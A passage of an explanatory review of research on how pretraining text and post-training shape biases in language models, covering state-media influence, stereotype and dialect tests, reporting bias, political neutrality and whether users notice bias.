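Checkpoints from a single model can't show how different post-training would have changed it. To test this, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped the tuning data between two base models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B. They trained each base model on both of the collections of example answers that developers had originally used to tune them. They repeated each combination with three random seeds (numbers that determine chance details such as the order of the examples), which produced twelve models.

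They then measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have found in people. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what percentage to allocate to some purpose, either directly or after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The score compares the two answers and runs from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model erred in the same direction as people.

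The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as its bias pattern and measured the distances between these patterns. Models with the same base were about 11% closer together than models with different bases (1.18 against 1.33). Models with the same instruction data were only about 4% closer together than models with different data (1.24 against 1.28). The result was similar for Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had tuned on two shared datasets.

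Some of these biases hardly showed before tuning. One is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, the base versions of OLMo and T5 scored 0.04 and −0.03. After tuning on their original data, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the researchers swapped the tuning data, most of the OLMo models still had negative scores and most of the T5 models still had positive ones. Tuning brought the bias out, but its direction depended largely on the base model. Comparing only the base and tuned versions would have suggested that the bias came from post-training.

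The experiment doesn't show that the text was responsible, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in corpus. To save computing power, the researchers also used LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. That may have limited what tuning could change, although the developers of the Llama 2 and Mistral models had trained all the parameters. The swapped data consisted of example answers, so the experiment didn't test the effect of ratings. Anchoring on a number is also very different from assuming that people eat eggs for breakfast, so the findings may not apply to assumptions of that kind.

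### Adding state-scripted news

A more direct way to test the influence of text is to add some to a model's training data and see what changes. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this in one of its six linked studies of how government-controlled media affect chatbots.

The researchers first looked for state media in training data, using 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 more from an app that teaches officially approved content. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large open corpus, 1.64% of documents shared long stretches of wording with these articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government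 or news sites, so most of the wording had spread to other parts of the web.

The researchers then gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases almost word for word, so their developers had very probably trained them on such text.

For the pretraining experiment, the researchers chose Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on very little Chinese. They continued pretraining versions of it on up to 64,000 Chinese documents, using either government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, or ordinary web pages for each version. They then tuned every version on the same English example answers and asked it, in Chinese, 144 questions about Chinese politics. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of a version that had been tuned without the additional pretraining.

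After training on just 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave the answer more favourable to China's government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Training on other state-controlled news or on web pages also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The other state-controlled news covered similar events in the same language, so the scripted wording evidently had an effect of its own. After the full 64,000 documents, the model trained on scripted news denied that China is an autocracy and called it a democratic country, while the model trained on web pages called it an autocratic state, as the original model did.

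Pretraining text can change which side a model takes, and at least some later tuning doesn't undo the change. But the tuning examples were in English and probably had little to do with Chinese politics, so they were a weak test of what a company's post-training could undo. The added documents came at the end of pretraining, and later text tends to have more influence on a model. Llama 2 also had little other Chinese text to outweigh them. Waight and colleagues present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training. The 80% figure measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much.

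The study looked for the effect in commercial models by asking them the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer came from which language, compared GPT-3.5's answers and chose the Chinese-prompted one as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. The result for China was similar when the questions came from real users and a model judged the answers.

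The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Where the press was less free, models gave more pro-government answers in the local language than in English. This is hard to explain if post-training gives a model one opinion of each government. But it doesn't prove that the pretraining corpus is the cause, because post-training data can differ between languages too.

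These audits used models that are now old, so the researchers repeated several of them with newer models. According to Solomon Messing, a co-author, every newer model they tested still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the less press freedom a country had, the more pro-government the answers in its language tended to be relative to those in English (correlation −0.89).

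Messing also reports that newer models had memorised far more state-media phrases than older ones, but the two groups were not tested in quite the same way. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, lists ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These received an extra instruction to continue the text without comment, and they could write 256 tokens where the older models could write 64. The new scoring method accepts a match anywhere in the answer, so a longer answer is more likely to contain one.

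In a separate ranking of nine newer models, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the answers most favourable to China in both languages. Its developer may have trained it on more state media or used post-training to align its answers with official views, but the ranking can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Comparing base and chat models

Bladon and Bent studied post-training by comparing the base and chat versions of seven models from seven companies. They wrote 79 short accounts of disputes between two countries, including one in which a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and interceptors shoot it down. They filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries and asked each model which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. The models had to choose "A" or "B", and the researchers recorded the probability of each letter,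 averaged over both orders of the countries. Their main results use the 31 disputes in which the preferred answer usually flipped between the two questions, as it should if the model favours one side.

The results are in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Zero means no preference, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. The table shows the English results for the four models from Chinese companies.

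| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 7B (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 9B (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 9B (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The three Western models, France's Mistral and the American Llama 3 and Gemma 4, all moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. All but Yi of the seven models therefore moved in the direction we might expect from their developer's home country. Seven coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as six to one one time in eight, so the count alone is weak evidence.

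The change in Qwen is far too large to be due to chance, and it held up under several checks. It stayed about the same size when the base and chat models received identical prompts. The chat model also favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, over one called Bretherland. Instructing the model to be as neutral as possible reduced its preference for China, but a clear preference remained.

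Reasoning made more difference. When the researchers let Qwen explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing, its log-odds in China's favour fell from 2.91 to 0.84, and it picked China's side hardly more often than the other. GLM moved away from neutral instead. It looked nearly neutral when it had to answer at once, but its log-odds were −2.47 after reasoning. A user who asks for an explanation may therefore get a different verdict from the one in the table.

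The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the test didn't work equally well on all of them. The Mistral base model gave "A" and "B" together only 0.04% of its probability in English, so its preference between them means little. GLM's base model behaved so differently from the others that it may already have been trained on instruction data. Bladon and Bent describe Qwen's base model as trained mainly on Chinese text, but nobody outside Alibaba knows how much praise of China that text contained.

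They also acknowledge that a neutral result from a base model could mean either that the model has no preference or that the test fails to reveal one. They think the Qwen result favours the first explanation, since the base model put nearly all its probability on the two letters and still didn't prefer either country. But Itzhak and colleagues' base models also looked unbiased on valid arguments, and they still largely determined the direction of the bias after tuning.

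The comparison also cannot show which part of post-training changed Qwen, or whether Alibaba intended the change. Training for another purpose, such as making the model more helpful, could have shifted its preferences as a side effect.

### Whether choosing other text helps

If pretraining creates stereotyped associations, developers could try to choose text that contains fewer of them. Yahia and colleagues tested this with their 25 models, whose pretraining data differed in the corpus used, the sources left out, the quality filter and the proportions in which two corpora were mixed.

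None of the changes to the training data reliably reduced bias. Removing Reddit helped with gender stereotypes but had mixed effects on racial ones. Removing any source the researchers tried, including Reddit, raised the bias score for physical appearance on one test and for religion on the other. Quality filters were just as unpredictable. Keeping only the top tenth of documents according to one classifier raised the overall score on one test by 3.7 percentage points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another.

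Some of these differences may be due to chance. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten copies of a Pythia model that differed only in their random seeds. The copies' overall scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 points on one test and 0.84 on the other. If the recipe models vary as much, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 1.7 and 1.2 points. The rise of 3.7 points is then probably real, but the fall of 1.85 may not be. The mixture that scored as more stereotyped than either of its ingredients may also have done so by chance, since it was only 1.6 points above the nearer one. Scores for a single type of bias vary even more between seeds. The score for physical appearance differed by as much as 19.4 points, so its rise after each removal is weak evidence of a real effect.

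All these recipes draw on mostly English text. Hanif, Azmi and colleagues (2026), in *IndoBias*, tried adding other languages. They wrote 544 pairs of Indonesian sentences about local stereotypes, such as whether Sundanese people are friendly or stiff, and native speakers confirmed that the stereotypes were familiar. They then produced versions in Javanese, Sundanese and Makasar. For the experiment, they trained IndoBERT, a small model that learns by filling in missing words, from scratch on six mixtures of text.

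On the Indonesian pairs, the model trained on a web crawl preferred the stereotype 58.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for the model trained on Wikipedia and 54.6% for the one trained on a news site. Hanif and colleagues suggest that editors had removed some of the prejudice from Wikipedia and the news. That is plausible, but the gap between the web crawl and Wikipedia models is only about 16 of the 544 pairs, and each model was trained only once.

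Adding text in local languages mostly raised the bias scores. When Javanese and Sundanese Wikipedia replaced a fifth of the Indonesian Wikipedia text, the model preferred the stereotype more often in every language tested. The web-crawl mixtures followed a similar pattern, except that the mixture with the most local text (40%) had a lower score on the Indonesian pairs.

This doesn't mean that local text is bad for a model. A model that can't read Javanese scores close to 50% on Javanese sentences because it is guessing. To learn the language, it must also learn what Javanese writers say about their neighbours. Local text may therefore reduce a model's population bias while increasing its fairness bias. The experiment didn't measure whether the extra text also weakened any Western defaults.

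The recipes changed the general mixture and had small, erratic effects, whereas Waight and colleagues added text about the subject of their questions and found a large effect. A developer who wants different answers about breakfast in West Java probably needs to add more text about it, since removing Reddit is unlikely to change those answers.

### Associations early, sides later?

The two main findings may be compatible. Word associations could form early in pretraining and then barely change, while post-training largely determines which side of a dispute a model's answers favor.

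Qwen2.5-7B allows a fairly direct comparison, because Hanif and colleagues tested the same base and chat versions as Bladon and Bent. Post-training moved the model's preference for China from even odds to 18 to 1. But its preference for the stereotype, averaged over all the Indonesian sentence pairs, only fell from 62.0% to 60.3%. The changes in Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 3 were also small, ranging from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 0.9. This agrees with what Yahia and colleagues found in English. Bhatia and colleagues found that example answers quickly changed models' stances on immigration, which also fits the idea that post-training sets opinions.

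The two kinds of test, however, also differ in form. The stereotype tests measure the probability a model gives to plain sentences, while the tests on disputes use multiple-choice questions. Post-training mainly teaches a model how to answer questions, so it might change any bias measured with questions and leave any bias measured with plain sentences unchanged. The contrast in Qwen could therefore come from the format of the tests rather than from a difference between associations and opinions.

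There is also evidence that the corpus influences which side a model takes. Waight and colleagues changed a model's answers about China's government with pretraining text alone. In Bladon and Bent's own data, all seven base models were also more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. Without Mistral and GLM, whose base models gave doubtful readings, the average difference is 0.17, which raises the odds by a little under a fifth. This difference is small, but it existed before post-training, and post-training didn't reliably increase it.

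Some preferences that seem to be new after post-training may be existing ones made stronger. All seven base models leaned slightly against China in English. If post-training only sharpened existing preferences, as typicality bias does in the preference-tuning formula, it would multiply each model's log-odds by some number above one, and every model would lean further against China. The three Western models did, and so did Yi, the supposed exception. Sharpening can't explain Qwen or Baichuan, whose preferences changed sign, or GLM, whose preference shrank. Something in those models' post-training must have favoured China, or at least reduced the bias against it.

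The reconciliation is therefore only partly right. There is fairly good evidence, at least in small models, that stereotyped associations form early and survive post-training. Post-training can reverse which side a model takes, as it did in Qwen. But the corpus also gives the model leanings, which differ between languages, and post-training may strengthen, weaken or leave them unchanged.

The stage at which default answers arise is less clear. The model associates "eggs" with breakfast, which suggests an early origin, but users see it as the answer to a question, and none of these experiments measured such answers.

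### An experiment that would decide it

Bladon and Bent suggest repeating their test on checkpoints from every stage of an open model such as OLMo. Researchers could add the stereotype pairs and a set of default questions, and present each item both as plain text and as a question. If the difference between associations and opinions disappeared when both were tested in the same form, the reconciliation would be wrong. This would take little compute, because the checkpoints already exist.

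But checkpoints show only when a bias appears, and belief bias shows how misleading that can be. To find the cause, researchers would have to vary the corpus and the post-training independently. They could pretrain identical models on two corpora, one written mostly by Americans and one with equal amounts of text from twelve countries. They would then tune one copy of each model on example answers and ratings from Americans, and another on answers and ratings from people in all twelve countries. They would repeat everything with several random seeds.

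Suppose the log-odds of an American breakfast over a local one came out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | American post-training | Twelve-country post-training |
|---|---|---|
| American corpus | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Twelve-country corpus | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The effect of the corpus is the difference between the row averages, 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0, and the effect of post-training is the difference between the column averages, 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. In this case, the corpus would matter twice as much as post-training. The inheritance view predicts a larger difference between the rows, and the post-training view predicts a larger one between the columns. If the reconciliation is right, the stereotype pairs should differ mainly between rows and the disputes mainly between columns.

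The difference between the columns might also be much larger in one row than in the other. The same post-training would then have different effects on different base models, as Itzhak and colleagues found for belief bias, and it would make little sense to ask which stage was responsible.

To help interpret Waight and colleagues' result, researchers could also add the same scripted documents at the start of pretraining in one model, at the end in another, and evenly throughout in a third. If the effect is large only when the documents come last, the 80% figure mostly reflects their position in training and overstates the effect of state media in an ordinary corpus.

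Itzhak and colleagues decided against pretraining models from scratch because of the cost. A well-funded university group should be able to afford the experiment with one-billion-parameter models, the size of Yahia and colleagues' recipe models, but only a large developer could find out whether the result holds for the models people use.

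## Whether a learned association is a fact about the world

Knowing when a model learned an association doesn't tell us whether the association is wrong. If a model links nurses with women because most nurses are women, removing the link makes the model less accurate about nurses. Defenders of the models argue that much of what critics call bias is knowledge of this sort.

### The case for accuracy

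Some of the best evidence for this defence comes from the researchers who introduced the word-embedding association test. An early draft of their work, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), compares the vectors of 50 occupation words with American employment statistics. Using a method similar to that test, they scored each occupation by how much closer its vector lies to female words, such as "she" and "daughter", than to male ones. These scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015. For 50 names that Americans give to both boys and girls, such as Kelly and Jamie, the scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the names' gender split in the 1990 census.

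*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) reports that such associations also follow changes in women's share of American occupations over the decades, and that occupations with about as many women as men have no measurable association with either gender. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) found a weaker correlation of 0.57, using British employment figures and different word lists.

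A model without these associations would predict text less accurately. A model is more likely to choose the right pronoun after "the plumber said that" if it has learned that most plumbers are men. Without the associations, it would also answer less truthfully when a user asks which jobs few women do. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues largely agree, and consider bias, in their broad sense of the word, necessary for intelligence. They distinguish prejudice from other bias only by its consequences, so they conclude that no purely algorithmic method could remove the prejudice and leave the rest.

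Correcting an association can also go too far. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked four chat models to invent more than 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations, and compared them with official labour statistics. Women are 15% of American engineers but were 78% of the engineers that Google's Gemini 2.5 invented. For software developers, the figures were 20% and 85%. All four models made most chefs women, although only 23% of American chefs are women. Similarly, *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) reports that in stories by ten models, the median share of male characters across 106 occupations was below 20%, compared with 47% in American labour statistics.

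The invented profiles also hide the pay gap between men and women. In the occupations with enough data, American men earn a median of $7,592 a year more than women, but three of the four models typically gave men and women in the same job identical salaries.

Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that safety training overcorrected the gender figures in some models. That is plausible, but they didn't test the base versions of the models, so they can't show that the developers removed an accurate association.

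### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation of 0.90 means that the occupations come in roughly the right order, but not that a model gets the proportions right. Suppose women hold 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% of the posts in four jobs, and a model describes every worker in the first two as a man and every worker in the other two as a woman. The model's figures of 0%, 0%, 100% and 100% are all wrong, but they correlate with the true ones at 0.95.

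Chat models often behave like this. In the typical occupation, every profile that DeepSeek V3.1 or Mistral-medium invented had the same gender. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 95.2% of its male characters engineers. The majority gender in the profiles did usually match the real majority, in 137 of van der Linden and colleagues' 164 combinations of model and occupation. A single profile of a typical worker may therefore be realistic, even though a thousand of them would describe a workforce far more segregated by gender than the real one.

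The match with employment figures also doesn't show whether the vectors picked up the employment pattern from text, the stereotype, or both, because people's stereotypes partly follow the figures. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) found that the gender associations of occupation words correlated at 0.51 with people's ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation is.

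### Reporting bias

More generally, text may not show how common things are, because people write about what is unusual or interesting and leave the obvious unsaid. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, called the resulting gap between text and reality "reporting bias". They measured it with Google's counts of phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. The word "murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times and "breathed" only 725,034 times, although everyone breathes and very few people commit murder.

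Traffic accidents allow a proper comparison because official statistics give the true numbers. The table shows the number of American crashes in 2006 and how often phrases such as "car crash" and "plane accident" appeared in the web text.

| | Crashes | Share of crashes | Mentions | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 97.7% | 1,748,832 | 66.7% |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 2.3% | 269,158 | 10.3% |
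| Plane | 83 | 0.002% | 603,933 | 23.0% |

There were about 52,000 car crashes for every plane crash, but only about three mentions of car crashes for every mention of a plane crash. A model choosing between these three words before "crash" would get the lowest loss on this text by giving "plane" a probability of 23%. The mentions also cover other countries, other years and films, so the figures don't correspond exactly. But plane crashes had roughly 18,000 times as many mentions per crash as car crashes did, and mismatched dates can't explain much of that difference.

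Gordon and Van Durme attribute the bias partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so people rarely mention that a man has two legs. People also write more about what they care about, so a report on a forest fire gives the number of houses burned but not the number of chipmunks killed.

This would distort a corpus even if everyone on Earth wrote an equal share of it. It also makes the breakfast example less certain. A region's writers may seldom mention a food that everybody there eats every morning, and the corpus would then underrepresent it for a second reason. Or food writers may mention it constantly. To find out, researchers would have to compare corpus counts with surveys of what people eat.

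Text does convey some obvious facts indirectly. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that they normally sleep every day. This may be why the occupation figures came out so well. An English writer who mentions a nurse for some other reason often goes on to write "he" or "she", and so reports the nurse's gender without meaning to.

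According to Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, large collections of common-sense facts have since overcome the problem in text. Such a collection can teach a model that people breathe, but it covers only what its compilers thought to include, and they may not think to include a custom they regard as universal.

Kamath and colleagues found that reporting bias is still a serious problem for models that handle images as well as text. People who caption a photograph rarely count the objects in it or say where one is relative to another. In LAION, a web collection of about two billion captioned images, the researchers estimated that only 0.1% of captions described a spatial relation such as "left of", while 3.2% contained the word "black". On tests of spatial relations, counting, negation and time, open models scored on average 54 points below people.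 Larger models, more data and captions translated from other languages weren't enough to produce these skills. Giving caption writers better instructions did help, producing two to three times as many mentions of number and position for the same pictures.

### Statistics, customs and judgements

A model's associations include accurate statistics, local customs and value judgements. They can all look like plain facts in an answer, but they go wrong in different ways.

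"Most engineers are men" is true of the United States. Adding the place, year and percentage makes the claim complete and lets anyone check it. Models usually go wrong by exaggerating the pattern, as Claude did with its male engineers, or by overcorrecting until the claim is false, as Gemini did.

An association based on a local custom is true where the writers live and false elsewhere. The link between eggs and breakfast is one example, and the gender of names is another. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues list Joan as a woman's name, which is right for nearly all Americans called Joan, but in Catalonia it is a man's name, as in Joan Miró. A model that calls a Joan from Barcelona "she" has applied a true association in the wrong place, and more data about Americans would only make it more confident in the mistake.

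Value judgements are different because specifying a place or date cannot make them accurate. When Zhou and colleagues gave models the survey statement that a man who cannot father children is not a real man, Llama-3 and BLOOM agreed. A survey can show how many people in Zimbabwe or Japan agree, but not whether they are right. A model can also judge people by how they write without stating an opinion of them.

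### Judgements of African American English

African American English is a dialect with its own regular grammar. For example, its speakers use "be" for things that happen habitually. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested what language models associate with people who write in it. Without mentioning race, they filled the gap in the prompt "a person who says ... tends to be" with a text in either African American or standard American English, then compared the probabilities of the adjectives that might follow.

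Their material included 2,019 tweets with standard English translations. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". With matched pairs like these, one can score an adjective x by averaging over the pairs:

score(x) = mean of log [P(x | African American version) / P(x | standard version)]

A positive score means that the dialect alone makes the adjective more likely, since the two versions have the same meaning.

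Across twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, text in African American English raised the probability of adjectives such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". Text in other dialects or with random errors didn't produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard English can't explain it. Hofmann and colleagues also compared the models' adjectives with those that Americans had chosen for African Americans in surveys since 1933, and rated the models' adjectives as more negative than those from any of the surveys. The comparison is inexact because the surveys measured opinions of a group of people, while the experiment tested a way of writing, and people may well think worse of the dialect than of the group.

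Dialect also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When they had to sentence a convicted murderer to life or death, they chose death 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. No real court would decide a case this way, but companies do use models to screen job applicants, and the models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

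When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 openly about African Americans, the adjectives most strongly associated with them were all positive, such as "brilliant". Training on human ratings seems to have improved only these open statements. On a scale from −2 to +2, the average favourability of the adjectives in them rose from 0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. The average for the adjectives that the dialect brought out went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, but the result agrees with the evidence that learned associations tend to survive post-training.

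More recent models still have this prejudice. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 by having them rate the same pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The researchers divided the average difference between the two versions by the standard deviation of the differences. On this scale, 0.2 counts as a small effect and 0.8 as a large one. When the models rated each tweet separately, the gap in "articulation" was between 0.59 and 0.69, always in favour of standard English, while the gap in "determination" was below 0.2. A low score for articulation may partly reflect a narrow idea of correct grammar, but that doesn't explain a low score for intelligence.

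The gaps generally grew when the models received both versions at once, by an average of 52% in DeepSeek-V3. This matters for hiring because a model that ranks applicants compares them with each other.

Naming the dialect in these side-by-side comparisons widened the gaps further for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also found more bias when the prompt stated that somebody spoke a dialect than when it showed the dialect in use. The models that Hofmann and colleagues tested became more positive when the prompt was explicit, but those prompts named a racial group rather than a way of speaking. Developers may have trained their models to describe African Americans positively without considering dialect.

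Kondapally and colleagues tried to remove the prejudice from LLaMA by training it to score both versions of a tweet as it had scored the standard one. When the model rated the versions separately, the gap narrowed for about half of the traits and widened for others. The results were just as inconsistent when it compared the versions side by side. The three models they tested date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

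### From a group to one person

Even an accurate statistic about a group can be a bad basis for judging one of its members. If a model labels every American engineer a man, it is correct about 85% of the time, but all of its mistakes are about women.

A hiring example shows how much a group average is worth once there is evidence about the person. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 40% of applicants from group B can do a job and only 20% of those from group A can. A test passes 90% of the people who can do the job and 10% of those who can't. By Bayes' rule, a group B applicant who passes has an 86% chance of being able to do the job:

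0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.86

For a group A applicant who passes, the same calculation gives 69%. If both pass a second, independent test, the figures become 98% and 95%. The gap between the groups shrinks from 20 points to 16 and then to 3, so an employer who can test people properly has little use for the group average.

The accuracy argument has some merit here, because after one test an applicant's group still provides some information. But if the employer always picks the applicant with the better odds, then when an applicant from each group has the same test result, the one from group B always gets the job. The difference in averages becomes a rule against group A. Whether that is acceptable is a question of fairness, and most people think applicants should not lose a job because of what others in their group can't do.

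The statistics may also result from unfair treatment. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés to American employers, changing only the names. Applicants with European-American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. Employment figures partly reflect such decisions, and a model that learns the figures and then screens applicants will help perpetuate the disparities in them.

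None of this reasoning could justify the verdicts in Hofmann and colleagues' trials. Even if conviction rates differed between speakers of the two dialects, a tweet about a bad dream isn't evidence that its writer committed a crime.

### How a claim loses its source

The figure for women engineers comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and describes the United States in 2023. Someone in Lagos can therefore see that it is about another country, someone in 2040 can see that it is old, and anyone who distrusts the Bureau can look for another source. When a model makes the engineer in a story a man, the reader isn't told where the underlying association came from or which country and year it describes.

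Knext, an older program that Gordon and Van Durme used to turn sentences into general claims about the world, illustrates this loss. From a large collection of books, news and blogs, it extracted 327 claims that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. A reader of the original sentences could tell whether a claim of the second kind came from a fantasy novel or from a writer who was denying it, but the extracted claims don't include that context. Gordon and Van Durme also repeat a story that Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people from that time in its data were famous.

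Dates disappear in the same way. Sentences that call George Bush the president remain in a corpus after he has left office. Associations between jobs and gender also change, and a model that learns from several decades of text may give an average that was not true in any year.

A modern language model keeps more information about its sources than Knext did. It can often work out from context what kind of person wrote a text, and it can supply a place or date when asked. But its default answer usually leaves these out. "People usually have eggs for breakfast" then has the same grammatical form as "water usually boils at 100 degrees", even though the first is about Americans. In some cases the source is lost before training begins, as with the Chinese state-media wording that other websites had copied.

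### What a neutral answer would be

A model can often give a fairly neutral answer to questions about statistics and customs. It can give the figure with its source, say what people eat in several countries, or ask where the user lives.

Neutrality is harder to define when the model has to produce examples. If a user wants 100 profiles of American engineers, including 15 women would match the workforce, and including 50 would represent the sexes equally. Either could be called neutral, but Gemini's figure of 78% fits neither standard. Van der Linden and colleagues warn that matching the workforce can make an unequal situation look natural.

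The question is harder still for value judgements. Zhou and colleagues argue that making models more representative of the world has a drawback, because the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, conflicted with human rights principles 2 to 4 percentage points more often. They also used charters from Asia, the Arab world and Africa, since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights can be criticised as a Western standard. The table shows the percentage of each model's survey answers that conflicted with each document.

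| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration | 13.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 15.6 | 14.0 |
| Southeast Asian declaration | 16.7 | 13.5 | 15.8 | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| Arab charter | 13.0 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 12.3 | 15.4 |
| African charter | 15.3 | 13.1 | 16.2 | 15.2 | 15.6 |

BLOOM and Qwen both did 2 to 4 points worse only against GPT-4, and only on the Universal Declaration and the African charter. GPT-4 did best on every document, but GPT-3.5 was about as WEIRD and did no better than BLOOM on any of the three regional charters, so WEIRDness probably doesn't explain why GPT-4 did better.

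Some of the supposed conflicts involve factual claims rather than value judgements. One survey question asks how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in the country's elections. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights. But reporting that a government blocks its opponents isn't defending the practice. Answering "never" would avoid the violation but be less accurate for many countries.

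Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It* (2025) that complete neutrality is out of reach but that developers can get closer to it. Listing several views requires choosing which ones to include, and refusing to answer requires deciding which questions are too contested, so neither is completely neutral. When Amayuelas and colleagues asked models for neutral passages on political topics, the passages they produced as neutral depended on the language of the request.

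Approximations are still useful, and some can be tested. A developer can change only the dialect of a job application, or only the country in a dispute, and check whether the model's judgement changes. On questions of value, a model's answer can include how opinion differs between countries and the standard behind any judgement. An answer that beating one's wife is never justified, with a citation to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, is not neutral, but readers can see its position and the grounds for it.

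## Whether users notice, and whether it changes what they think and write

Default answers seldom mention a source or a standard, so users usually have to notice for themselves that an answer fits some people better than others. Researchers have tested whether people notice bias in AI systems, and whether a biased system changes their opinions, decisions or writing. In most of these experiments the researchers planted the bias, which makes an effect easier to measure. But a model prompted to argue for standardised tests is not much like one that writes as if everyone has eggs for breakfast. Only two of the writing experiments used a model without planted bias, and they are the best evidence about ordinary defaults.

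### Noticing a skewed training set

Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, ran three online experiments with 769 people. They built a prototype system that reads emotions from faces and showed participants pictures from its training data. In one version every happy face was white and every unhappy face was Black, so a system trained on them could learn to treat skin colour as a sign of mood. In another, all the faces were white. The researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally.

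Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that most participants noticed no bias. In two of the experiments, most participants were white. For the last experiment, the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants and added versions with the races reversed, such as happy Black faces with unhappy white ones. Black participants were more likely than white participants to see a bias, often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

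Participants instead judged the system by its mistakes. When it classified white faces correctly and Black faces incorrectly, they called it biased, and they largely ignored the pictures it was trained on.

However, answering the question about equal treatment also requires some idea of how such systems learn. Without it, a few participants may have seen that all the happy faces were white but not concluded that the finished system would treat people unequally.

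The experiments used a face classifier, and chatbot users are probably in a worse position. They can't look through the corpus, and they often don't have the cue that worked in the experiments, which was a visible mistake. Anyone can see that a system has called a smiling face sad, but spotting the error in "people usually have eggs for breakfast" requires knowing what people eat in places such as Ethiopia or West Java. The results for Black participants suggest that a reader in West Java would notice sooner, but the experiments didn't test this with text.

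Users seem to know about bias in general. In *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026), a survey of 100 students, 86% agreed that AI learns unintentional bias, and 74% named training data as a cause. But they gave mixed answers about whether they had encountered such bias themselves.

### People who go looking

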